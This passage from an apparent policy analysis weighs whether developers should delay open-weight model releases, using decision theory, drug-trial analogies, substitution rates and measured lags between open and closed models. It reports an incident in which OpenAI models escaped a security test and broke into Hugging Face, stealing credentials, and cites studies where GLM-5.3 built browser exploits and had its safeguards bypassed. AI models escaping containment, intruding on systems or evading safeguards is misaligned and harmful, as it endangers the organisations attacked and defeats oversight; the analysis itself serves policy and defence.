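That extrapolation is rough. Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, which probably makes recent models look shorter-lived than they are, although the trend held up in her checks on the models' minimum age. Scientific papers also take months to appear, so they may be a poor guide to how fast businesses change models. Downloads give some evidence of wider use. *Beyond the Binary* reports that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on the Hugging Face website in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

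The delay loss is easy to calculate if a model's usefulness halves at regular intervals. If it halves every h months, a wait of t months loses a share 1 − 2^(−t/h) of its total value:

| Time for usefulness to halve | One-month stage | Three-month stage | Six-month stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11% | 29% | 50% |
| 12 months | 6% | 16% | 29% |
| 24 months | 3% | 8% | 16% |

The hosted stage in the running example is worthwhile if the delay loss is no more than 23.7%. If the stage takes three months, it is worthwhile for a model whose usefulness halves every year, but not for one whose usefulness halves every six months. If the benefits faded over time but the damage from a dangerous release did not, the limit would be 18.1%, and the three-month stage would only just be worthwhile for the model whose usefulness halves every year.

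The loss from delay is harder to estimate for research that needs the weights. Such research includes any analysis that someone may want to rerun later on exactly the same model. Trišović cites evidence that two hosted models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, changed their behaviour within three months. When a provider retires a model, the work that relied on it may become impossible to reproduce. While the weights are withheld, researchers have to use an older open model or accept that risk.

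*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of what advanced open-weight models contribute to the economy. It instead uses estimates for broader kinds of sharing, which put the benefit of open science to the European Union at €65–95 billion a year and the long-run benefit of open-source software at 2.2% of national income. A developer can't use either figure to work out what three months without one model would cost. But the size of the benefits from openness strongly affects which policy is best. In simulations for *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, hosted access was the best policy in 31.5% of cases when the extra benefits of openness were in the lowest quarter of their assumed range, and in 6.5% when they were in the highest quarter.

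### The attack on Hugging Face

Defenders sometimes need local weights too. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which runs the website where developers usually publish open models. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff then tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

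The company's staff first tried leading commercial models through APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They finished in hours work that would usually have taken days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

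This is good evidence that hosted access to a strong model can fail to provide a benefit that open weights do. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only in mid-June, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). If Z.ai had held back the weights for a three-month stage, Hugging Face couldn't have used them.

The company might have managed with an older open model, though it doesn't mention trying one in its disclosure. In that case, delaying GLM-5.2 would have lengthened the investigation by whatever extra time the older model needed. If no other model would do, the investigation would have been slower for a few days, during which the company would have known less about what the intruder had taken.

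Hugging Face also lacked the right kind of hosted access, which was part of the problem. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models that had escaped from a security test. OpenAI (2026) later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, its requests might have gone through, but it would still have had to send the stolen credentials to another company.

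Some commentators drew much broader conclusions. In an opinion piece for CEPA, a policy institute, the consultant Brian Williamson argued that restrictions would at best delay determined attackers and could leave defenders worse off. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models are the fastest way to equip every defender, though his business depends on such models. We can't tell from one incident how often defenders need local weights, or whether a given release would help them more than it helped attackers. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

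Its practical advice was to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. A defender who does this loses less when a developer delays the next release, because they already have a model they can use. Hosted access is a weaker fallback, since someone else can remove it. When Anthropic had to switch off its two models in June 2026, security experts urged the US government to lift the ban (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*).

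### The developer's losses and everyone else's

The developer counts its own profit, which doesn't include the days the investigators lost or the months the museum lost. A delay may make money for the developer while its users pay more, because during a hosted stage it can charge for access that people would otherwise have had by downloading the weights.

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated these incentives with an economic model in which companies choose how open to make their AI models and other developers choose which ones to build on. Using data from Hugging Face, they found that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to the company. Companies must therefore be publishing mainly for longer-term reasons. If so, a stage may cost a developer very little in the short run, as long as no rival takes its place in the meantime.

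Some private losses aren't losses to society. If customers use an equally good competitor's model instead of a delayed one, the developer loses and the competitor gains. Similarly, part of the $25 billion in savings is profit that would pass from closed-model companies to their customers, so society would gain less than users would.

The developer also bears only part of the harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* writes a private laboratory's objective as

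U = π − χJ

where π is its profit, J is the total harm to society and χ is the share of that harm that falls on the laboratory, for example through lawsuits. Suppose the developer in the running example would keep 10 of the 100 points of benefit as profit and bear 1% of the damage, or 4 points. Its private decision threshold would be 10 ÷ (10 + 4), or 71%. An alarm from the hosted stage raises the probability of danger only to 53%, so a developer looking after its own interests would publish anyway. The stage is worth nothing to that developer, though it is worth 15.5 points to society.

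So a developer may skip a stage that society needs, or may prolong a stage because its hosted service is profitable, even though society would be better off without the delay. When a company says it can't wait, or says it is waiting out of caution, it helps to ask how much of the loss or gain from waiting is the company's own. The calculations below use society's losses.

### When to stop testing

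A lecture that Chase Coleman co-wrote traces the problem of when to stop collecting evidence to Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, who were analysts in a US government statistical group at Columbia University during the Second World War. A problem they met there led the mathematician Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis. In a sequential experiment, the researcher decides after each observation whether to make another, instead of fixing the number in advance.

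*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) gives a general account of how best to decide when to stop gathering information and act. At every step, one can act or take another observation. Acting wrongly causes a loss, and so does each observation. One should continue only while another observation, including the choices it opens up, is worth more than the loss from taking it.

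For the developer, let p be the current probability of danger, p′ the probability after the next stage, d the delay loss per stage, and V(p) the value of deciding as well as possible from now on. Then

V(p) = the largest of:

- publish: 100 − 500p
- withhold: 0
- run another stage: (1 − d) × E[V(p′)]

Suppose the developer can repeat the hosted stage as often as it likes, each repetition is independent, and an alarm always ends the process with a decision. The first stage is worth running if the delay loss is below 23.7%. Of the original 1,000 hypothetical models, 905 pass that stage without an alarm, and 50 of those are dangerous. Publishing at that point is worth 72.4 points.

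A second stage would raise an alarm for 25 of the 50 dangerous models and about 43 of the 855 harmless ones. Withholding all of these would avoid 25 × 400 = 10,000 points of damage and forfeit 4,275 points of benefit, a net gain of 6.3 points per model across all 905. This raises the average value per model from 72.4 to 78.7 points before accounting for the delay, so the second stage is worth running if the delay loses no more than 6.3 ÷ 78.7, or 8.0%, of that value. The same calculation applies to later stages.

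| Clean stages so far | Chance of danger | Chance of danger if the next stage raises an alarm | Value of publishing now | Largest delay loss the next stage repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 53% | 50.0 | 23.7% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 37% | 72.4 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 24% | 85.1 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 14% | 92.0 | none |

After three stages without an alarm, an alarm in the fourth would still leave the probability of danger below the 20% threshold, so a fourth stage isn't worth any delay.

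The values in the table exclude past delay. That delay has reduced the value of publishing now and of publishing later by the same proportion, so it shouldn't affect the choice between them. A developer that has already waited six months has no more reason to keep waiting than one that reached the same probability of danger in a week.

Comparing whole plans gives the same answer. With a delay loss of 5% per stage, publishing at once is worth 50 points, and planning for one, two or three stages is worth 62.2, 64.3 or 61.9, so the developer should run two. At 10% per stage, it should run one. The limits on delay loss apply when harms and benefits fade together. If only the benefits fade, the limits for the second and third stages fall slightly, to 7.0% and 1.2%.

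The decline is steep because a stage without an alarm halves the number of dangerous models left to catch and makes later alarms less likely to be correct. In the first stage, 53% of alarms are correct. By the third, only 24% are, so most alarms would stop a harmless release.

A developer that could keep testing after an alarm would do better. Once it has decided to withhold the weights, further stages cause no delay loss because they hold up no release. After one alarm and three clean results, the probability of danger would be 14%, low enough to publish. Allowing for such repeats raises the limits for the four stages to about 25%, 11%, 5% and 2%. Even the fourth stage then has some value, because the developer could respond to an alarm by running a fifth. This assumes that alarms are partly random. If a permanent quirk makes a harmless model set off the monitoring every time, repeating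 the stage won't clear it.

### Stages that miss the same things

Repeated stages are unlikely to be independent in practice. A developer that watches the same users with the same monitoring for another three months will probably miss whatever it missed before.

Suppose half of all dangerous models lead to conspicuous misuse, which a stage catches 80% of the time, and half to well-hidden misuse, which it catches 20% of the time. The first stage still catches 50 of the 100 dangerous models, so its limit is still 23.7%. But 40 of the 50 it misses have well-hidden misuse. A second stage of the same kind would catch only 16 of those 50 instead of 25, and would justify a delay loss of at most 3.1% instead of 8.0%. A third would have no value, because an alarm would raise the probability of danger to only 16%. A second stage that could only reproduce the first stage's results would also have no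 value.

Correlated false alarms have the opposite effect. A harmless model that didn't trigger an alarm in the first stage may be less likely to trigger one in the second, which makes a later alarm more believable. But after a clean stage, the main worry is usually a danger that the monitoring can't detect, and more of the same monitoring does little to reduce that worry.

The developer would do better to use a different method for the second stage. Suppose that stage is a laboratory attack on the model, and it catches 80% of the dangers that hosted monitoring tends to miss but only 20% of the conspicuous ones. It would catch 34 of the remaining 50 dangerous models and justify a delay loss of up to 12.5%, which is more than an independent repeat of the first stage could justify. If the two kinds of testing can run at the same time, the developer gets both results after a single delay.

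### How medicine prices the wait

Health economists make much the same calculation when they decide whether to pay for a new treatment now or wait for another trial. Eckermann and Willan (2008), in *The Option Value of Delay in Health Technology Assessment*, compare three choices: adopt the treatment without a trial, delay it and run a trial, or adopt it and run a trial. If adoption is irreversible, delaying for a trial is better than adopting without one under the same condition that a stage has to meet: the expected value of the trial's evidence must exceed its expected cost, including what patients lose by not receiving the new treatment in the meantime.

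*Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) corrects a common overestimate of a trial's value. Analysts used to multiply the value of the evidence per patient by the number of future patients, leaving out only those in the trial. But other patients also need treatment while researchers recruit subjects, follow them and analyse the results, and the evidence comes too late for them. Suppose 10,000 people a year develop a disease, the treatment will be relevant for ten years, and a trial of 1,000 people takes three years. The old method assumes that 99,000 people benefit from the evidence, but only the 70,000 who develop the disease after the trial can. Accounting for this delay makes trials less likely to be worthwhile and favours smaller ones.

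The standard of proof should also depend on how much harm waiting does. The US drug regulator usually accepts a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used national data on death and disability to weigh the side effects of a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They found that the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is nearly always fatal, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

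An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), gives results for 25 leading causes of death, including these five. Severity runs from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death).

| Disease | Severity | Best limit on approving an ineffective drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
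| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Their calculation counts the harm from delay. If the drug works, each extra patient in the treatment half of the trial postpones it for everyone. They assume this does 0.004% as much harm as rejecting the drug would. In the best trial for pancreatic cancer, delay therefore loses about 4% of an effective drug's value, compared with almost 10% in the best trial for prostate cancer. Drugs for pancreatic cancer, the deadlier disease, should get a shorter trial and a lower standard of proof.

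The hosted stage in the running example can be worth running even though it lets through 50% of dangerous models, twenty times the usual 2.5% limit for ineffective drugs. To reach 2.5%, a developer would need more than five clean, independent stages, and the later ones wouldn't be worth any delay, as the table of stages shows.

Adopting a medical treatment differs from releasing model weights in several ways, most importantly in that it can be reversed. A health service can adopt a treatment, keep studying it, and stop paying for it if the results are bad. Eckermann and Willan show that this can be the best choice when the cost of reversal is low enough. AI developers can do the same only with models they host, because they can't recall weights they have released.

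Someone who downloads a model can also injure any number of people who never used it. Montazerhodjat and Lo multiply an average harm per patient by the number of patients, which counts only harm to people who take the drug. And attackers may wait until a trial ends before misusing a model, whereas a drug's side effects can appear during the trial.

Delay hurts an AI developer more than a drug regulator. In the example of the ten-year treatment, 2.5% of the patients would miss out on the treatment because of a three-month pause. The same pause could reduce an AI model's value by a sixth or more. Drug researchers can also look up how much harm a disease does, while a developer has to estimate both the benefit of its model and the damage it might do. In medicine, differences in such figures were enough to move the best limit from about 1% to 28%.

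## How much harm withholding can still prevent

Withholding a dangerous model prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't have done without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that open models should be judged by this marginal risk, which has to be measured against their substitutes. A substitute is another model, obtained by any route, that gives someone roughly the same capability.

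The −400 points in the running example already exclude harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose they consist of 100 points of good and 500 points of added harm, and then a substitute appears that can do half of what the developer's model does. How the substitute affects the decision depends on who can get it.

| Who can get the substitute | Value of publishing if harmless | Value of publishing if dangerous | Publish now | Follow the hosted stage | Largest delay loss the stage repays |
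|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | −400 | 50 | 65.5 | 23.7% |
| Attackers only | 100 | −150 | 75 | 78 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary users only | 50 | −450 | 0 | 20.3 | any |
| Both | 50 | −200 | 25 | 32.8 | 23.7% |

If only attackers can get the substitute, perhaps by stealing another company's weights, 250 of the 500 points of harm will happen whatever the developer does. An alarm from the hosted stage would still justify withholding the weights, but withholding them would prevent so little harm that the stage is hardly worth any delay. If attackers could do at least 62% of the harm without the model, even an alarm wouldn't justify withholding it. If only ordinary users have the substitute, perhaps as a hosted service that screens its customers, the case for waiting gets much stronger. If everyone has it, the stakes halve but the best decision stays the same. So the existence of a substitute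 is not, by itself, an argument for publishing.

### Who finds a substitute first

Daniel Commey built the economic model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* around this difference between groups. It includes sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and scattered defenders, such as open-source maintainers. While a developer withholds its AI model, each group may find a substitute at any moment. A group's substitution rate, λ, is its chance of finding one per unit of time, and its average wait is 1 ÷ λ.

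For illustration, Commey gives attackers a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders a rate of 0.70, which imply average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The rates for separate routes to a substitute add up. An attacker's 0.95 might consist of 0.25 for stealing weights, 0.30 for training a copy on a hosted model's outputs and 0.40 for a foreign company's release. Actors who want the capability more, or can pursue it more cheaply, put in more effort and have higher rates.

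The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights would give the model to everyone at once, so this is also the chance that publishing makes a difference to that group. If the model's usefulness to the group is q, then

capability that publishing adds at time t = q × e^(−λt)

With the illustrative rates, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after a year. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it would help defenders more, so withholding it favours attackers. In general, withholding favours whichever group finds substitutes faster. This also holds over the whole future, discounted at a rate ρ. A group that has to find its own substitute, at rate λ, gets λ ÷ (λ + ρ) of the discounted access it would have had from immediate publication. At Commey's discount rate of 35%, that is 73% for attackers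 and 67% for defenders.

This reasoning can favor open weights, but Commey also gives cases where publishing helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose attackers get substitutes at a rate of only 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, as might happen if most defenders could buy hosted access and most attackers couldn't. After a year, publishing adds 0.82 units of capability to the attackers, about 3.7 times the 0.22 it adds to the defenders. In another case, attackers get substitutes faster than defenders, at 2 a year against 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to them. After a year, the attackers have an 86% chance of already having a substitute, yet publishing still adds slightly more to them (0.68) than to the defenders (0.61).

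### The rate at which publishing becomes better

Commey also derives the substitution rate above which publishing beats permanent hosted access, assuming that damage rises in proportion to capability. Let K be the total harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the capability from today, discounted to the present. Let N be the net gain from everything else that publishing changes, which is the benefit to users and defenders minus misuse by less capable attackers and a penalty for irrevocability. Withholding prevents only the part of K that comes before the attackers find a substitute, so publishing is better when

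N > K × ρ ÷ (λ + ρ)

which puts the threshold at

λ* = ρ × (K − N) ÷ N

Suppose K is 100 points, N is 40 and ρ is 35%. The threshold is then 0.525 a year, so the developer should publish if sophisticated attackers would find a substitute within 1.9 years on average. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year, withholding would prevent only 27 of the 100 points of harm and give up 40 points of other gains, so the developer should publish. If N were 20, the threshold would be 1.4 a year, or an average wait of under nine months, and the developer should withhold at the same rate.

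There isn't always a threshold. Publishing is better whenever N is at least as large as K, however slowly attackers find substitutes, and worse whenever N is negative, even if attackers already have a substitute. So a government that justifies publishing by saying a hostile state already has an equivalent model still has to show that N is positive, because the equivalent model means only that withholding won't slow that state down.

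### Attackers with no other route

N can easily be negative because of opportunistic attackers, people who would misuse a model if they could download it but can't steal weights, train a copy or buy access through a front company. Their substitution rate is close to zero, so publishing the weights gives them nearly all of the model's capability.

A few opportunists can be enough to reverse the ranking. At the illustrative rates, publishing has added 0.50 units of capability to the defenders and 0.39 to the sophisticated attackers after a year. If a unit prevents 10 points of harm in defenders' hands and causes 10 in those attackers' hands, publishing prevents about 1.1 points more harm than it causes, before counting the opportunists. But it also adds a full unit to the opportunists. If that unit causes more than 1.1 points of harm, publishing does more harm than good. That would be true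 even if the opportunists were only a ninth as destructive as the sophisticated attackers.

Recent open models seem to offer a lot of help to people who could never steal a model's weights. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 on the Firefox web browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code for security fixes before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from those fixes to the flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser. With about $1,000 of computing, it could produce a web page that read files and stole passwords from anyone who loaded it. Plenty of people who couldn't steal weights could afford that. But the experimenters were AI researchers, and a novice might not know what to ask for.

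Safeguards that a skilled attacker can remove may still deter a casual one. Commey finds them worth including whenever the misuse they deter outweighs the legitimate work they obstruct. GLM-5.3's safeguards probably deter little misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone with GLM-5.3's weights can check the result for that model.

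### Measuring how far open models trail

Nobody has measured the substitution rates in Commey's model. The nearest available evidence is how long open models take to match closed ones. The UK's AISI measured this for cyber skills in July 2026, using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two candidates for the strongest open model at the time.

It first gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software and breaking encryption. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, 25 needed one to three years of security experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

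AISI then had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then.

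AISI concluded from the two tests together that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers. They leave out the attacker's time and the work of finding a target.

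AISI notes that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI had only a few such networks, so it gives the longer lag less weight. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the measured lag is probably slightly too long. It warns against applying the result beyond cyber skills. Commey adds that AISI hasn't published its 2025 results model by model, so outsiders can't check how much the gap has narrowed.

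### Newer measurements and other abilities

Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 within weeks of AISI's tests. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a harder test, on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since solved parts of it too.

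The research group Epoch AI combines about fifteen cyber tests, most of which involve building attacks on known flaws, into a single index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses this index to compare GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) updates the July work with three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Claude Mythos 5, the closed model it matched, dates from June.

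Epoch AI and Raschka both measure general ability with indexes that combine many tests, but Epoch AI reports an average lag while Raschka calculates one for each release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the software tasks that open and closed models can complete. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data for models released up to October 2025.

| Ability | Source | How far open models trailed |
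|---|---|---|
| Cyber, July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Cyber, GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Cyber, Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | about 5 months |
| Length of software tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| General, up to October 2025 | AISI | 4–8 months |
| General, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | Raschka | 64 days |
| General, Amazon Ergo at release | Raschka | 175 days |

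The estimates agree fairly well, given how different the methods were. It isn't clear that the gap is still closing. AISI thinks the cyber lag has "broadly held" since July, and Epoch AI earlier estimated the average general lag at three months, slightly less than its current figure.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on general ability but about five months behind on the simulated networks. If a developer worried about cyberattacks used the general figure, it would therefore overestimate how quickly attackers could find a substitute. Neither figure is a reliable guide for a developer worried about biological weapons.

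An average lag may also be a poor guide to how quickly open models will catch up after a sudden advance. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. In July, AISI cautioned that its results didn't show whether open models would match that jump as quickly as they had matched earlier ones. The later result for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that they matched it about as quickly.

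### Turning a lag into a chance

Suppose a developer takes 5.5 months, the middle of AISI's range, as the average time until attackers find a substitute. If a substitute has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, the chance that a stage of t months ends before one arrives is e^(−t/5.5). That is 34% for a six-month stage and 58% for a three-month stage. On average, attackers would lack the capability for 3.7 months of the six-month stage and 2.3 months of the three-month stage. Withholding the weights forever would raise that average to only 5.5 months.

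These results depend on the assumption of random arrival. Suppose instead that a substitute always arrives between 4 and 7 months after the stage begins, with every time in that range equally likely. The average arrival time is still 5.5 months, and a six-month stage still has a one-in-three chance of finishing before the substitute arrives, but a three-month stage now always finishes first.

The starting point of the count also matters. AISI counts from the release of the closed model, but the developer of an open model usually begins its stage later. If the stage begins three months after a closed model reached the same level, a substitute that takes 4 to 7 months from that point is only 1 to 4 months away. A three-month stage would then finish before the substitute arrives a third of the time, and a six-month stage never would.

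Commey's model needs a separate substitution rate for each group, but the lag between models is a single number for the whole world, even when it is measured from the right starting date. Some attackers won't have to wait for an open model, because they can steal weights or get round the safeguards on a hosted one. Others will wait longer than the lag suggests. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so an attacker with one ordinary computer still had no usable copy when the weights came out. The substitute also has to be good enough for the attacker's task. A model that matches another at finding flaws may be much worse at carrying out an attack, as GLM-5.2's two different lags suggest.

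Commey concludes that the published lags leave both groups' rates unknown. Estimating them would require finding out how long particular kinds of attacker and defender take to get a model that meets their needs. Until then, a developer can use the lag as a rough starting point and adjust it for the people it is worried about, down for a state agency and up for a teenager with a laptop.

### The next open model

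The lag behind closed models is also a flawed measure for a company about to publish the strongest open model, because the company's own release helps determine that lag. Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the time Moonshot took to catch up with a closed model. It doesn't show how long everyone else would have waited for another developer to publish an equally good model if Moonshot had withheld the weights.

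Opportunistic attackers have almost no way to get a substitute until somebody else openly releases one, so withholding can keep the capability from them until then, but no longer. An open release also reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Commey's model can't represent this because it assumes that each group finds its substitute independently.

The wait for the next open model can be much shorter than open models' lag behind closed ones. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out 70 days later and scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 followed 13 days after that and scored higher again. The differences are smaller than the index's margin of error, so the three models were roughly equal, which is enough for one to substitute for another. If such models arrived at random every 70 days on average, a three-month stage would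 end before the next one arrived only 27% of the time.

The wait for a comparable open model can also be longer. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model in early December was about three months behind the best Chinese one. If no other Chinese developer had been close to Moonshot, withholding Kimi K3.1 Pro might have delayed open models of similar ability by months.

GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model when it came out in mid-June, according to CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models. If Z.ai had withheld the weights for three months because of those capabilities, Moonshot would have published Kimi K3 less than halfway through the delay. Kimi K3 is much larger and got further than GLM-5.2 through the same simulated attack, so withholding GLM-5.2 after that would have protected people only from attackers who could run it but not Kimi K3.

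## How rival releases weaken the case for waiting

A developer that holds back its weights can't make its rivals do the same. If another company publishes an equally capable open model halfway through a stage, the developer may lose users it hoped to win, and anyone who wanted to misuse such a model no longer needs the developer's copy.

### A rival that may end the wait

The simplest way to allow for rivals is to treat their releases as random events. McDonald and Siegel do this for a project whose benefits can suddenly drop to zero, for example because another innovator brings out a better or cheaper version. The yearly chance of this gets added to the discount rate, and the rest of their rule stays the same. In the earlier case with a 4% discount rate and 20% volatility, β was 2 and benefits had to reach twice the costs. A 20% yearly chance of losing the project raises the discount rate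 to 24%, so

0.02 × β(β − 1) = 0.24

which gives β = 4 and a required ratio of 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33. The right to build a canal whose benefits only just cover its $1 billion cost falls in value from $0.25 billion to about $0.11 billion.

At that rate, a rival has only a 5% chance of publishing during a three-month stage. With the earlier average of 70 days between comparable open models, the chance is 73%.

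How much the developer loses if a rival releases first depends on how much it would have gained by going first. Suppose it keeps a tenth of the benefits of its release and bears a tenth of the damage, so its decision threshold is the same 20% as society's. Suppose also that it would lose 40% of the value of its release if a rival went first, because users would settle on the rival's model. The expected loss is 0.73 × 0.4, or 29%. That exceeds the 23.7% that the hosted stage can offset, so the developer should publish now if it considers only its own interests. If users would switch to the newer model whenever it appeared, going first would gain only a few weeks of use, and the loss would be much smaller.

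Society doesn't lose the benefits when a rival supplies them, but it gets the harm too. Suppose the rival's model is equivalent, is dangerous exactly when the developer's is, and comes out without a stage. If the rival goes first, the result is worth 50 points on average, the same as if the developer had published. Otherwise the developer can act on what its stage finds. Waiting is then worth

0.73 × 50 + 0.27 × 65.5 = 54.2

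before any loss from delay. The stage adds 4.2 points instead of 15.5, and the largest delay loss it repays falls to about 8%. Even that may be generous, since a rival that hasn't published by the end of the stage might do so a month later, in which case withholding only postpones the harm.

Competition gives society a reason to want the weights published sooner only if a rival will soon release a model that is as useful to attackers.

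### Leaders and followers

A developer may also release earlier than it otherwise would because it fears that a rival will go first. Economists call this preemption, and the standard analysis is Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985).

The analysis compares two payoffs. The leader's payoff, L(t), is what a company gets by releasing at time t, before its rival. The follower's payoff, F(t), is what it gets if the rival releases at time t and it then picks its own best moment. Very early on, the product is so poor that each company would rather follow. Once L exceeds F, each would rather lead, so each tries to release slightly before the other. This moves the first release earlier, to the moment when L equals F. One company releases then and the other releases later, but both end up equally well off because the race to be first has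 eliminated the advantage of leading.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies this to two AI developers. In one numerical case, a model's quality after t units of development is 1 − e^(−t), the first to release gets 70% of the market, and profits are discounted at 10% per unit of time. The leader's payoff is then

L(t) = 0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t))

A developer with no rival would release at t = 2.40, when quality is 0.91. A follower would also release at t = 2.40 and earn 0.215 from its 30% of the market. The leader's payoff reaches 0.215 at t = 0.38, when quality is only 0.32, so competition shortens the wait before the first release by more than four-fifths.

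One of Qi's two developers should release at 0.38 and the other at 2.40, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's analysis, rather than both at 0.38 as Qi concludes. If both released at 0.38, they would split the market and earn 0.153 each, and either could earn 0.215 by waiting until 2.40 instead. This correction makes the race look much less destructive. Qi's measure of social welfare, which subtracts the harm done by poor-quality models, is −0.59 when both release at 0.38, 0.06 when one releases at each date, and 0.71 with the best possible timing.

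Qi cites four leading models released in November 2025, supposedly within six days, as evidence of simultaneous release. But the dates in the preprint span as many as 12 days, and all four were hosted models. The corrected theory also predicts staggered releases.

Qi also concludes that more competitors mean earlier releases, which may well be true, but the preprint doesn't prove it. By its formula, a third developer would bring the first release forward from 0.38 to 0.17. The formula assumes that leading and following remain equally good with three companies, and Fudenberg and Tirole showed that this doesn't hold in general for more than two firms.

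### Why rivals may hold back

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both companies can wait until the date that is best for them jointly. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) shows how uncertainty can lead both firms to wait in this way. Two firms can each pay a fixed sum to start research on the same patent, whose value moves up and down at random. Once started, each project has a constant chance of success per year, and the first firm to succeed gets the patent's full value.

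A firm that starts first gains a lead, but its rival then starts sooner too, because waiting now risks losing the prize. Both firms can foresee that the lead would be short, so they may prefer not to start the race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the finish.

Her formulas can give either outcome, as two examples show. Both assume a discount rate of 4% and a patent whose value has no upward or downward trend. With a volatility of 20% and a success rate of 20% a year, a firm without rivals should start once the patent is worth 2.4 times the cost of the research. With a rival, one firm starts at 1.26 times the cost and the other at 2.93. With a volatility of 40% and a success rate of only 2% a year, a firm without rivals should wait until the patent is worth 11.2 times the cost, but two rivals can both wait until it is worth 14.9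 times the cost. They might still race in this second case, but both would do worse, so Weeds considers waiting more plausible. Two cooperating firms would do better still by starting one of the projects earlier.

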